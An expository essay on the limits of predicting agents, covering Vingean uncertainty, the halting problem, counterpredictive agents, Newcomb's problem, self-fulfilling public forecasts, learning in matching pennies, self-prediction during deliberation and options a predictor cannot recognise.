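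One of Frosini's examples is a contest between virtual robots. Suppose the observer can distinguish three conditions of a robot (intact, damaged and destroyed) and four levels of crowding in the arena. That makes twelve combinations, so if the robot survives for more than twelve steps, the observer must see some combination twice. If the robot always did the same thing after the same combination, everything between the two sightings would repeat forever and nothing could destroy the robot. But Frosini assumes that every entity has a finite lifetime, so the robot must have done something different after a combination the observer had already seen.

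The proof is correct, but it applies to many things that aren't intelligent in the usual sense. One example is a candle that burns for five hours in a still room and then goes out, watched by an observer who can only tell whether it is lit. For almost five hours, whenever the observer sees the candle lit, it is still lit a minute later. Then the observer sees it lit, and a minute later it is out. The only thing the observer can't predict is when this will happen, yet by Frosini's definitions the candle is contradictory and intelligent enough for the theorem to apply.

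Frosini discusses a similar objection about a pendulum that never stops swinging. He replies that a human observer can easily imagine stopping or destroying the pendulum, so its survival should be tested in the observer's imagination, where it wouldn't last long. The same reply would deal with the candle. But it changes the model to fit our usual idea of intelligence, a change the theorem doesn't require.

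The theorem also doesn't depend on how well the observer reasons. Someone who notes how long the candle has been burning can distinguish more states than someone who only sees that it is lit, and so has a higher limit, but needn't be any cleverer. Frosini shows that an observer with coarse information will eventually see the same apparent situation lead to different behaviour. This has more to do with missing context than with the agent being a better player.

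Frosini also ran three computational experiments. In one, a player guesses before the deal whether each card after the first in a deck of ten will be higher or lower than the one before it. No fixed sequence of guesses wins for more than 50,521 of the 3,628,800 possible orders, so a player who wins for more than that must have changed strategy. This illustrates the limit well, although a player could change strategy at random.

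In another experiment, 1,000 players each met the same 20 people, and everyone either cooperated or didn't. About half of the players made the same choice every time, and the others switched at random at least once. The highest scorer was a switcher in all 100 runs. Frosini counts this as support for a link between intelligence and contradiction, but none of the players chose intelligently, and there is a simpler explanation. The players who never switched could only get one of two totals in each run, one for always cooperating and one for never cooperating. The switchers' totals varied widely, and the best of several hundred varied scores will nearly always beat two fixed ones.

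### Why the result can be predictable

Vinge's principle is only about moves. Vingean uncertainty also includes being fairly sure of the result, and this needs a separate explanation.

In his essay on Kasparov in Read the Sequences, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can predict that they will reach the airport without being able to predict which way his friend will go at any junction. He would be equally confident of arriving if they had started from a different part of the city.

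To make this prediction, he needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough, and knows the city well enough. He doesn't need to know the map. If a road is closed, his friend will take a different route to the same destination.

In a comment on the essay, one reader compares this to a thermostat set to 20°C. Someone who knows the setting can predict the room's temperature, but can't predict when the heating will come on without knowing the weather and how many people will be in the room. The comparison is useful because nobody thinks the thermostat is smarter than the predictor, who knows exactly how it works and lacks only some facts about its circumstances. With Kasparov, the predictor can see the whole board but lacks the skill to evaluate it. In both cases, someone can predict the result without knowing the acts, because the agent adjusts its acts to reach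 that result.

Predicting the result can leave far less uncertainty than predicting the moves. The novice's logarithmic penalty of 4.32 bits a move adds up to about 173 bits over forty moves. If the novice gives the champion a 90% chance of winning and the champion wins, the penalty is 0.15 bits. This penalty is small partly because a game has only three possible results, and "the champion wins" covers a huge number of final positions. But someone who gave each result a probability of one third would have a penalty of 1.58 bits, so the novice does know something about the result.

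The result is predictable only if the agent is good enough for the task and faces no comparable opposition. If two equally strong champions play each other, the novice can't predict the moves or the winner.

An observer can learn from an agent's record, as most people do with Kasparov, or from its design that it is good enough to win. Deep Blue's programmers knew how it searched through continuations. Arbital argues that this knowledge gave them good reason to believe it was trying to win and reasoning effectively about how to do so, even though they didn't know its moves in advance.

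The same issue arises for an agent that designs another agent or changes its own program. As Arbital points out, the designer has to approve the new design without knowing exactly what the new agent will do. Since it can't check each act individually, the designer has to show something that holds for all of them, for example that the new agent will take an act only if it has good evidence that the act serves the goal.

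### Deep Blue and the random imitator

Suppose an observer assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves. Arbital describes a hypothetical player, RandomBlue, that picks its moves at random using those same probabilities. If the observer thinks there is a 15% chance that Deep Blue will play a certain move, RandomBlue plays it 15% of the time.

In any position, the observer has the same expectations about Deep Blue's next move as about RandomBlue's, but expects Deep Blue to play much better. The difference is clearest when the observer is the chess novice, who gives every legal move the same probability. RandomBlue then plays completely at random, and even a novice should be able to beat it.

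A better forecast makes RandomBlue stronger, but it will still blunder. If the observer assigns a total probability of 1% in each position to moves that lose the queen for nothing, RandomBlue has about a 33% chance of playing at least one in forty moves, whereas Deep Blue may never play one. The observer can't rule out that one of these moves is good, and so gives them some probability.

The probabilities give the likelihood of each move by Deep Blue, but not its reason for playing a move, which is that it has found that move better than the others. The observer knows that Deep Blue chooses this way but can't do the calculations to find out which move it will choose. Arbital describes this as a lack of logical omniscience, meaning that the observer can't work out everything that follows from what they know. A logically omniscient observer would give 100% to the move Deep Blue was going to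 make, and RandomBlue would then play exactly as Deep Blue does.

Another reader of the essay in Read the Sequences contrasts Kasparov with a pinball. Someone who knows the probability of each bounce can work out where the ball will end up without thinking of it as having a goal. But to predict the result of Kasparov's game, an observer needs to know that he is trying to win, as well as the probability of each of his moves.

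### An example with three moves

A small example shows where the agent's advantage over the imitator comes from. An observer rates three moves, A, B and C, at 0.60, 0.55 and 0.30, which could be the chances of winning after each move. Each move's true value is either 0.2 higher or 0.2 lower than its rating, with equal probability and independently of the others. The observer knows this but doesn't know which ratings are too high. The agent sees the true values and plays the best move.

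If A is worth 0.80, the agent plays it, because B is worth at most 0.75 and C at most 0.50. This happens half the time. If A is worth only 0.40, there are three possibilities:

- B is worth 0.75, and the agent plays B. This has a probability of 1/4.
- B is worth 0.35 and C is worth 0.50, and the agent plays C. This has a probability of 1/8.
- B is worth 0.35 and C is worth 0.10, and the agent plays A after all. This also has a probability of 1/8.

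The observer should therefore give A a probability of 5/8, B 1/4 and C 1/8. The agent's average result is

$$\tfrac12(0.80)+\tfrac14(0.75)+\tfrac18(0.50)+\tfrac18(0.40)=0.70$$

The random imitator plays the three moves with the same probabilities, but its choice has nothing to do with their true values. On average, each move is worth only what the observer rated it, so the imitator's average result is

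$$\tfrac58(0.60)+\tfrac14(0.55)+\tfrac18(0.30)=0.55$$

| Move | Observer's rating | Probability that each player plays it | Average value when the agent plays it | Average value when the imitator plays it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 5/8 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.55 | 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.30 | 1/8 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The agent does better than the imitator because it plays each move when that move is good compared with the others. The observer can predict this advantage without knowing which move the agent will play.

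The imitator does even worse than the observer, who could average 0.60 by always playing A. So the best available forecast of a stronger player's moves can be a bad guide to playing. The observer should give C a probability of 1/8 because the agent sometimes has a good reason to play it, but neither the observer nor the imitator ever has such a reason.

### Is a surprising move better than the best one the observer saw?

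Arbital also claims that when Deep Blue plays a very unexpected move, an observer should mostly expect it to be better than the move they had thought was best.

The argument is that if Deep Blue plays an unexpected move, it must have rated that move above the one the observer expected. This could be because the expected move is worse than the observer thought. But the unexpected move also had to beat all the others, so it is probably much better than it looked. For RandomBlue, a surprising move only means that the random draw picked a move the observer had good reason to rate low.

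In the three-move example, C is the surprising move. The agent plays it only when it is worth 0.50, well above the observer's rating of 0.30 and also above A, which must then be worth 0.40. But 0.50 is less than the observer's rating of A, which was 0.60. The claim is therefore false in this example if it means that the surprising move is worth more than the observer's rating of the best move.

Arbital also says that when Deep Blue plays a move its opponent thought unlikely, the opponent should expect the rest of the game to go worse for them than they had thought. In the example, the opposite is again true, because the surprising move should lower the observer's estimate of the agent's result. The observer expects the agent to get 0.70 on average before the move, and should lower this to 0.50 after seeing C. C is the best move available, but the agent's choice of it reveals that both of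 the moves the observer preferred were bad.

Adding more moves wouldn't change this, because C can never be worth more than 0.50. The way the observer's ratings might be wrong does matter. Suppose instead that the ratings of A and B are exactly right, and that C is worth 0.75 with probability 0.1 and 0.25 otherwise. Its average value is still 0.30, so the observer rates all three moves as before. The agent now plays C only when it is worth 0.75 and plays A the rest of the time, so the agent's average result is 0.615.

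In this version, both claims are true. When the agent plays C, the move is worth more than the 0.60 the observer expected from the best move, and the observer should raise their estimate of the agent's result from 0.615 to 0.75.

The difference is in why the agent preferred C. It could be that C is better than the observer thought, or that A is worse, or both. Let $V_A$ and $V_C$ be the true values of the two moves and $r_A$ the observer's rating of A. Taking averages over the cases in which the agent plays C, the surprising move is worth more than the observer's rating of the best move when

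$$E[V_C-V_A] > r_A-E[V_A]$$

The left side is how much better C is than A. The right side is how much the observer overrated A. In the first version, C is better than A by 0.10, but the observer overrated A by 0.20, so the condition fails. In the second version, C is better by 0.15 and the observer didn't overrate A at all, so it holds.

So the claim is most reliable when the observer judges obvious moves well but strange ones poorly. This is often the case in chess, where a quiet move that develops a piece is usually worth about what it seems to be, while giving up the queen is usually terrible but occasionally wins the game. If a much stronger opponent gives up the queen, the observer should probably expect to lose soon.

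The claim is less reliable when the agent may be in more trouble than the observer realises. A champion might give up a piece because every normal move allows checkmate. The sacrifice is then the best move available, but the champion's position is worse than the observer thought. If the observer isn't sure how good the player is, the surprising move could also be a mistake.

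## Limits on prediction when the agent's program is known

Vinge's principle doesn't rule out predicting an agent by running its program. But running a program takes time, no shortcut works for every program, and some agents react to the prediction.

### The cost of running a program

Suppose a chess program takes a billion steps to choose a move. Someone who runs a copy on an equally fast computer learns the move at the same time as the program's opponent, which is too late to count as a prediction. To learn it earlier, they need a faster computer, a head start or a way to find the move in fewer steps.

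Some programs have shortcuts. A program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to a million, one at a time, takes about a million steps. Someone who knows the formula $n(n+1)/2$ can get the answer, 500,000,500,000, with one addition, one multiplication and one division.

No shortcut can predict the output of every program. Suppose a predictor could take any program with a limit of a billion steps and work out in half a billion steps whether it will output yes or no. A programmer could then write a program that runs this predictor on the program's own text and outputs the opposite of whatever is predicted. The new program would need only slightly more than half a billion steps, so the predictor should get it right. But the prediction would always be wrong, so no such predictor can exist.

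The halting problem removes the time limit. The problem is to find a method that can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing used the same trick in 1936 to show that no such method exists. If one did, a programmer could write a program that applies the method to its own code, then runs forever if the method predicts it will stop and stops if the method predicts it won't, so the prediction would be wrong either way.

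In *A Turing test for free will* (2013), the physicist Seth Lloyd applies both arguments to agents. He treats an agent as a program that receives a description of a decision problem and answers yes, answers no, or never reaches a conclusion. As *Free agency and determinism* (2021) explains, Lloyd adapts Turing's proof to show that no general method can predict what such agents will decide. Because real decisions usually have deadlines, he adds a version about time, which shows that agents in general can't know what they will decide without going through a process at least as involved as the decision itself. This holds whether or not the agent's decisions involve randomness.

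The proofs show that every prediction method fails for some program, but it may be a different program for each method. Anyone can predict a program that always answers yes. A chess program with three minutes for each move always stops, so the halting problem doesn't arise, and someone with a faster computer can predict its moves by running it. The program may also spend all three minutes on a position where one move is far better than the rest, and a predictor who sees this will have the answer in seconds. So neither result shows that a particular agent is unpredictable. That would require showing that there is no shortcut for predicting its program and that nobody can run the program fast enough.

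Lloyd thinks we have the impression of free will because we cannot foresee our own decisions. That may explain the impression, but it is less clear that free will itself requires unpredictability. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) defends only the weak claim that free will and unpredictability are related. It acknowledges that many people would still call their actions free if a computer in another room had predicted all of them days ahead.

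### Bob and the prediction machine

The computer in the other room doesn't reveal its prediction to anyone. An agent can be much harder to predict if it learns what the prediction is.

The blog post *Does deliberation limit prediction?* describes a machine that predicts what people will do next with 99% accuracy. One test subject, Bob, rebels against predictions. If someone tells Bob there is a probability of 50% or more that he will do something, he doesn't do it, and if they give a lower probability, he does. The machine is also 99% accurate about Bob, as long as he hasn't seen its prediction. The researchers then ask it what Bob will do if they show him the prediction.

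Whatever the machine answers, Bob will try to do the opposite. The post traces the problem to three assumptions that can't all be true:

- **Prediction:** there is a process that always accurately predicts the outcome of any process.
- **Rebellion:** there is a process that, given a prediction of its own behaviour, always does something else.
- **Co-implementation:** someone can successfully feed the predictions of the first process into the second.

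The halting problem has the same structure, and people usually respond to it by rejecting the assumption of a perfect predictor. In the grandfather paradox, where a time traveller tries to kill his grandfather before the traveller's father is conceived, people usually say instead that the attempt must fail.

It is hard to deny that Bob can rebel, because even a very simple device can. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. If someone enters the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and vice versa. Philosophers call such an agent or device counterpredictive. Denying co-implementation is also unattractive, since the predicting machine would have to break down, or Bob would have to mishear, every time anyone tried the experiment. The remaining option is to reject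 the assumption of perfect prediction. The machine can't always be right about people who see its predictions, though it could still be right 99% of the time about people who don't.

### Knowing the answer without being able to give it

*Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) shows that even the predictor may know what Bob will do.

In their version, Bob has to choose 0 or 1. The predictor has to write a number $P$ on a slip of paper at a fixed time before Bob acts, and Bob then reads it. The prediction is correct if $P$ equals Bob's choice $A$. But Bob always does the opposite, so $A = 1 - P$, and a correct prediction would need

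$$P = 1 - P$$

Neither 0 nor 1 can be a correct prediction, because Bob reads the slip and chooses the other number. Suppose the predictor writes 0 whenever it can't find a correct prediction. Everyone, including the predictor, can work out beforehand that Bob will then choose 1. But the predictor can't correct the slip by writing 1, because Bob would then choose 0. More information about Bob or more computing power wouldn't help, since the predictor can already work out how he will respond to either number.

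Rummens and Cuypers explain this by distinguishing an external predictor, who stands outside the universe and has no effect on it, from an embedded one, whose prediction is a physical event inside it. In a deterministic universe, the initial conditions and the laws determine both what is written on the slip and what Bob does. The embedded predictor is right only if the two match, and nothing guarantees that they will. An external predictor's answer can always match what Bob does, because it affects neither the slip nor Bob.

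Predictors are part of the universe, but their predictions often have almost no effect on what they predict. An astronomer who calculates where Jupiter will be next year doesn't have to allow for the calculation's gravitational effect on Jupiter. Similarly, someone who predicts Bob's choice and keeps quiet has little effect on that choice, unless Bob can find out what they think.

### If Bob can work out the prediction himself

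An agent who wants to defy a prediction may be able to work it out without being told. Michael Scriven's *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) describes an agent who knows everything the predictor knows and can repeat the predictor's reasoning. If that information implies that the agent will choose one option, the agent will work this out and choose another. The information therefore implies either a false prediction or no prediction. Scriven concluded that such an agent's choice is essentially unpredictable, even if determinism is true.

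In Scriven's formulation, the argument requires an agent who values surprising the predictor more than the difference in value between its best and worst options. If that difference is larger, the agent is predictable even though it would prefer not to be. For example, if surprising people is worth £5 to Bob and he can have either £100 or nothing, he will take the £100 even if he knows that everyone expects it.

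Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found that Scriven's argument tacitly assumes the predictor and the agent can both have enough computing power at once. The predictor needs enough to finish the prediction, because otherwise its failure is unsurprising. The agent needs enough to finish copying the prediction, because otherwise it can't act against it. But how much each needs depends on how much computing the other does, so it may be impossible for both to have enough.

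Suppose, for illustration, that a predictor and an agent each try to trace the other's reasoning, and that this takes 1,000 more steps than the other has available. If the predictor has $x$ steps and the agent has $y$, the predictor can finish only if $x \geq y + 1000$, and the agent can finish only if $y \geq x + 1000$, so at most one of them can finish. If the predictor has 50,000 steps and the agent has 10,000, the predictor finishes, the agent doesn't, and the prediction is correct. If the step counts are swapped, the predictor can only guess.

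For any predictor there could be an agent that it can't predict, and for any agent there could be a predictor that can predict it. This is much weaker than Scriven's claim that one agent could defeat every possible predictor. Lewis and Richardson also consider an agent that can calculate without limit and so could always outlast the predictor. They reply that if both were unlimited, either both could finish or neither would ever stop, and they don't accept that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

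This seems a good answer to Scriven's version, in which the predictor keeps the prediction secret. It doesn't help a predictor who has to write the prediction on a slip that Bob will read, because Bob then doesn't need to calculate it.

### Is the problem missing information or computability?

Ismael gives a further reason to doubt that anything inside a deterministic universe could predict everything in it. A set of past events determines a future event only if no other events could interfere. According to relativity, what happens here one second from now can depend on what is happening now up to 300,000 kilometres away, because light from there will arrive in time. No signal from those events can have reached a predictor here yet.

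This limit is real, but it probably isn't why someone would fail to predict the box with two lights, since they can shield the box from outside influences and read its entire program. They fail because of the other effect Ismael describes, interference, in which the prediction is one of the causes of the thing predicted. Her shortest example is to ask a predictor whether the answer it is about to display is "no". Both "yes" and "no" would be wrong. If the question is instead whether the answer will be "yes", both answers are right, and the predictor can choose freely between them.

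The philosopher Victor Gijsbers gave an explanation closer to the halting problem. In 2021 he constructed a version of the paradox that depends on undecidability, meaning that no procedure can settle the question, and claimed that undecidability is at the root of every version. Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, accepts that the example works but rejects the general claim, because the paradox also arises in some clear cases where everything is decidable. The slip of paper seems to be one of them, since if the predictor writes 0 by default, anyone can easily calculate that Bob will choose 1.

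### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem also involves an agent and a very accurate predictor, but the agent doesn't see the prediction. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. The agent can take only a closed box, or both that box and an open one containing £1,000. The predictor has already put £1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

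If the predictor is 99% accurate, people who take only the closed box get £990,000 on average and people who take both get £11,000, which is a reason to take only the closed box. But the money is already in the closed box or it isn't, and in either case taking both yields £1,000 more. Philosophers still disagree about which argument is right. A predictor therefore can't assume that two agents with the same goals, options and information will choose the same way, because they may have different theories of rational choice.

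Unlike Bob's case, Newcomb's problem involves no contradiction, even with a perfect predictor, because the agent can't make its choice depend on a prediction it can't see. A contradiction becomes possible if the closed box is made of glass. Consider an agent who takes both boxes if it sees the million and only the closed box if it sees that the box is empty. If the predictor expects this agent to take one box, it puts in the million and the agent takes both. If it expects the agent to take both, it leaves the closed box empty and the agent takes only that box, getting nothing. The predictor is wrong either way, so the agent is as counterpredictive as Bob.

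### When a published forecast can still be right

Many forecasts have to be public. Election forecasts and traffic reports affect the people they are about, yet some of these forecasts turn out to be right.

Suppose a traffic service announces $p$, the share of commuters it expects to use a certain bridge. A forecast of heavy traffic puts people off, so each commuter uses the bridge with probability $0.8 - 0.6p$. If the service announces 80%, only 32% of commuters will use it. If it announces 32%, about 61% will. But there is one forecast that comes true once people have reacted to it:

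$$p = 0.8 - 0.6p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{0.8}{1.6} = 0.5$$

If the service announces 50%, half the commuters use the bridge, so the forecast is self-consistent. The service could find this forecast without knowing the formula by announcing each day the share that used the bridge the day before. If it started at 80%, its next forecasts would be 32%, 61%, 44% and 54%, with each error 60% as large as the one before.

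In 1954, the economist Herbert Simon and, separately, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, used this idea to argue that correct public predictions are possible in the social sciences. They relied on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. For a single probability, the theorem can be seen on a graph of the actual chance of the act against the announced one. The curve starts at or above 0 and ends at or below 1, so if it has no jumps, it must somewhere meet the diagonal line on which the two chances are equal.

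Bob's curve jumps over the diagonal without touching it, because he always does the act if the forecast is below 50% and never does it if the forecast is 50% or more. If his chance of doing the act fell steadily from 100% to 0% as the forecast rose from 49% to 51%, a forecast of 50% would be self-consistent. It wouldn't be very informative, though, since its penalty would be one bit, the same as for a forecast of a coin toss.

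Scriven thought that a counterpredictive agent could falsify statistical forecasts as easily as exact ones. In his example, the predictor concludes that the agent will choose from the first half of its options $r$% of the time, and the agent chooses from that half $(100-r)$% of the time. But under this rule, a forecast of 50% would come true. To falsify every statistical forecast, the agent would need a rule with a jump, like Bob's.

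The argument from Brouwer's theorem has other difficulties. A population contains a whole number of people, so the true curve always has small steps. In a large population this hardly matters unless many people switch at the same forecast. The theorem also guarantees only that a self-consistent forecast exists, and the forecaster still has to find it. The forecaster may also have less freedom than the argument assumes. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

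There can also be more than one self-consistent forecast. Suppose a bank's customers all withdraw their money if the announced chance of the bank failing is 50% or more, and otherwise leave it there. A forecast of either 0% or 100% would come true if announced, so knowing the customers' rule perfectly doesn't tell the forecaster which to announce.

### Players who are trying to predict each other

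So far, only one side has been making predictions. In many games, both players try to predict each other, act on their predictions, and can see each other's actions.

Foster and Young, in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, use the game of matching pennies. Two players, A and B, each turn a penny to heads or tails at the same time. If the pennies match, B gives A a prize, and if they differ, A gives B one. When the prize is always a dollar, and each player values money in proportion to its amount, the game has one Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies that are each a best reply to the other), in which both players choose heads with probability one half. Each player can then correctly predict the other's probabilities but not the other's next move.

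Foster and Young then change the prizes:

| | B plays heads | B plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays heads** | B buys A an ice cream cone | A buys B a coke |
| **A plays tails** | A buys B a bag of chips | B buys A a milk shake |

Neither player knows how much the other likes these things. They play once a day, their tastes don't change, and each can learn about the other only from past moves. For simplicity, each player cares only about that day's result.

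Suppose that for ten days B has played tails on odd days and heads on even days. A predicts tails for day eleven, and so plays tails for certain. If B is good at predicting A, B expects this and plays heads, which makes A's prediction wrong. There is no pair of definite moves that both players could have predicted correctly. Both can be right only if at least one of them chooses at random and the other has the probabilities approximately right.

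But a perfectly rational player chooses at random only when heads and tails are worth the same to them. Suppose B values eating the chips at 5 and drinking the coke at 4, and puts the cost of buying the cone at 3 and the shake at 6. If B thinks A will play heads with probability $q$, heads is worth $-3q + 5(1-q)$ to B and tails is worth $4q - 6(1-q)$. These are equal only when $q$ is exactly 11/18. If past play has led B to put $q$ at 0.127, heads is worth about 4.0 and tails about −4.7, so B will certainly play heads.

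B's prediction could be exactly 11/18, but the probability of this is zero. B's prediction depends on B's initial beliefs and the moves so far. Ten days of play can go in only $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576, different ways, so B has at most that many possible predictions on day eleven. B's tastes could lie anywhere in a continuous range, and the chance that they make B indifferent at one of these predictions is zero. The same is true for A and on every other day, so on any given day at least one player is predicting badly.

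The economist James Jordan had already used this kind of argument for players who care only about today. Foster and Young's theorem also covers players who plan ahead, as long as they give later payoffs less weight than earlier ones. It makes the following assumptions:

- The game is a small random variation on a two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and in which every equilibrium gives every action some probability.
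- Chance fixes the payoffs once, before play begins. Both players know the range the payoffs come from, but each knows only their own.
- Both players are perfectly rational and learn only from the moves they observe.

Under these assumptions, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other. The average squared error in that player's forecasts of the other's next strategy doesn't shrink to zero, no matter how long they play, although the forecasts need not be wrong every day. The players' strategies also don't come close to a Nash equilibrium, except during occasional periods.

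The proof for players who plan ahead is longer but reaches the same conclusion. If both predicted well for a long stretch, neither could expect to gain much from the other, because each can roughly break even by tossing a fair coin. If either then favoured one action heavily, the other would foresee it and profit, so both would have to play at random for many days in a row. They would do so only if they were exactly indifferent between their actions, which almost no payoffs make them.

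An observer can sometimes predict a game better than its players can. In games like matching pennies, if each player assumes that the other will play heads as often as they have in the past and chooses the best reply, the long-run frequencies of heads and tails approach the equilibrium probabilities. An observer who forecasts these frequencies will be close to calibrated over the whole game, even though the players' forecasts of each other's next move are persistently wrong. An observer who also knew both players' preferences and learning rules could predict nearly every move, because the players almost never choose at random.

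### Could rational players learn to predict each other after all?

The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had earlier proved a seemingly opposite result. As Foster and Young explain, Kalai and Lehrer's players start with beliefs about their opponents' strategies and revise them by Bayes' rule. If these beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give the opponents' actual strategies a positive probability, however small, the players learn to predict with probability one.

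Both theorems are correct, so in Foster and Young's games the players' beliefs can't contain a grain of truth. John Nachbar had already argued that this condition is hard to satisfy. Suppose each player in matching pennies believes that the other is tossing a coin with some fixed bias, and considers every bias possible. Each player's best reply on almost any day is to play heads for certain or tails for certain, and which is best changes as the game goes on. So neither player is tossing a coin with a fixed bias, and both have ruled out what the other is actually doing. Widening the beliefs tends to change the best replies too, and Nachbar argues that it is hard to find any plausible set of beliefs that contains the best replies to it.

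The theorem depends on perfect rationality, which limits its importance for real players. A player who follows the softmax rule always chooses at random, with probabilities close to 50–50 whenever heads and tails are worth nearly the same. The argument that nobody ever randomises doesn't apply to this player, so two slightly erratic players might learn to predict each other's probabilities fairly well. The uncertainty about payoffs also matters, because when both players knew the prize was a dollar, each had a correct prediction to make.

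Kakade and Foster (2008), in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, study a similar setting in which each player chooses the best reply to a public prediction made by an algorithm. They show that if the algorithm meets a weak form of calibration, the frequencies of play approach a mixture of Nash equilibria, and the predictions are often close to one of these equilibria. This doesn't contradict Foster and Young, because forecasts can be calibrated on average without being close to what each player is about to do.

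### Predicting one's own choice

Several philosophers have argued that people can't sensibly assign probabilities to their own options while deciding what to do, even though an agent usually knows its own goals and beliefs better than anyone else does. Researchers have tested in language models whether this self-knowledge puts an agent in the best position to predict itself.

Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi gave two arguments that people cannot assign probabilities to their own options while deciding between them. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, examines and rejects both. The first argument assumes that a person's probabilities are revealed by the bets they are willing to make. Suppose someone is choosing between tea and coffee, and a friend offers a bet that costs £9 and pays £10 if they order coffee. They can make £1 by accepting the bet and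 ordering coffee, so unless they prefer tea by more than £1's worth, the bet is a good one however unlikely they were to order coffee before. Their willingness to bet therefore reveals what they would gain by ordering coffee, not how likely they thought they were to order it.

Spohn and Levi also argue that these probabilities would be useless. The philosopher James Joyce partly agrees. He thinks "I will probably do it, so I should do it" is always bad reasoning. But he sees no need to ban the probabilities, because they don't affect the decision. The formula for an act's expected utility doesn't include the probability that the agent will perform it.

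*Does deliberation limit prediction?* describes an exception. If Bob enjoys acting against predictions, including his own, then what he expects himself to do affects how much he would enjoy each option. He can take this into account without committing a fallacy, but he may be unable to predict himself correctly while also doing what he prefers.

Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, argues that people can assign probabilities to their own choices while deliberating, and that denying this has strange consequences. In one example, a man is deciding between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and knows that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't assign a probability to going to Iraq, he can't assign one to his wife worrying either. Hájek also finds it odd that onlookers could assign a probability to someone's choice when the person choosing, who has better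 evidence, could not.

Liu and Price (2019) reply in *Heart of DARCness* that such gaps are common. They imagine Miss Marple, who was 75% sure before lunch that the butler did it and is now pacing the garden thinking about new evidence. It would be misleading to say that she is still 75% sure, and she hasn't arrived at a new figure yet. Someone making a decision is in much the same position regarding what they will do.

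On one view, there is also a deeper limit on predicting one's own choices. Suppose a guest at a bed and breakfast is deciding whether to order toast, and the owner asks whether they expect to order it today. The guest can answer only by deciding. The guest's phone might predict the order from past breakfasts, but it isn't responsible for the decision. On this view, people can still know what they are going to do, but they know it by making up their minds, not by weighing evidence about themselves.

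Liu and Price suggest that much of the dispute is about words. Joyce allows agents to assign their own choices probabilities that reflect how far a decision has progressed, while Levi objects to probabilities that feed into the decision. Liu and Price read both as agreeing that agents should not use such probabilities in reasoning about what to do. This seems right, and it means the dispute has few consequences for anyone else trying to predict the agent. Others can still assign probabilities to a person's choices even if that person can't do so while making them.

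The difference is most noticeable when the choice is hard to carry through. Vavova's *Deliberation and prediction* describes two people who each have a 30% chance of running a marathon. One has kept only 30% of past resolutions to exercise, and the other needs to win a place through a lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. But the first person would be wrong to treat their own perseverance as a lottery draw, because it is up to them whether they keep training.

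Vavova doesn't think they should ignore the 30%. A smoker who knows that most attempts to quit fail can try in a less stressful month and ask friends for help. If this works, the forecast of failure has made failure less likely, just as the forecast of heavy traffic on the bridge made heavy traffic there less likely.

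## Mechanisms the predictor does not know

Everyone knows what options a smoker, Bob, and people playing matching pennies have, so a predictor who predicts their choices wrongly has misjudged known options. The person in the tenth century, however, didn't know that air conditioners were an option.

### Three grades of surprise

A mechanism is novel to a predictor who doesn't know it and so hasn't counted it among the options. Surprises differ in how much the predictor would have to learn to see that the option works:

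- An underrated option is on the predictor's list, but the predictor thought it unlikely.
- An overlooked option is missing from the list, but the predictor can see that it would work as soon as someone describes it.
- An unrecognisable option is missing from the list, and the predictor can't see that it would work, even from a full description, until they learn some new facts.

Suppose an observer in the tenth century expects a neighbour to escape the heat by moving to the hills, and thinks channelling a stream under the floor is possible but too much work. If the neighbour digs the channel, the observer underrated that option. If the neighbour hangs wet cloths in the windows, the observer may have overlooked this option but will understand it immediately, because they know how cold a wet shirt feels in the wind.

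The air conditioner is unrecognisable. An exact drawing would show the observer a closed loop of pipe, partly in the room and partly outside, with a fluid in it, a compressor on one side and a narrow opening on the other. To see why this cools the room, they would need to know four things:

1. A liquid boils at a higher temperature when the pressure is higher. The same fluid can therefore boil at about 5°C in the low-pressure pipe indoors and condense at about 45°C in the high-pressure pipe outdoors.
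2. A liquid absorbs heat when it boils and releases the same heat when it condenses. So the fluid can pick up heat in a room at 24°C and release it into a garden at 35°C.
3. Some substances boil at these temperatures under pressures that a metal pipe can withstand.
4. An electric current can turn a motor, and the motor can drive the compressor.

The observer already knows something like the second fact from the wet shirt. But without the first, they have no reason to think heat could move from a cool room to a hot garden. They might well predict that a pipe running through the garden would make the room hotter.

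Arbital adds the condition that nobody runs the machine for the observer, because a demonstration would convince them within minutes, even if they didn't know why it worked.

An agent that can use strategies of this kind is strongly uncontainable for that observer. This differs from Vingean uncertainty, which the novice can have about the champion's moves even when he knows all the rules of the game. Strong uncontainability depends on the observer and the domain. Modern engineers are strongly uncontainable for someone in the tenth century trying to predict how they will cool a house, but not for another modern engineer, and not for anybody in a game of tic-tac-toe.

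### Probabilities for options that aren't on the list

When a predictor underrates an option, the logarithmic score can penalise the low probability they gave it. An option missing from the prediction has no probability, so the score counts it as zero, which isn't quite what the predictor believes. Schipper (2025) points out in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* that someone who gives an event zero probability is certain it won't happen and would happily bet everything they own against it, whereas someone unaware of the event has no opinion on whether it will happen or not.

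The most that a predictor can do in advance is to reserve some probability $r$ for "something else":

$$p(a_i)=(1-r)\,q_i,\qquad p(\text{something else})=r$$

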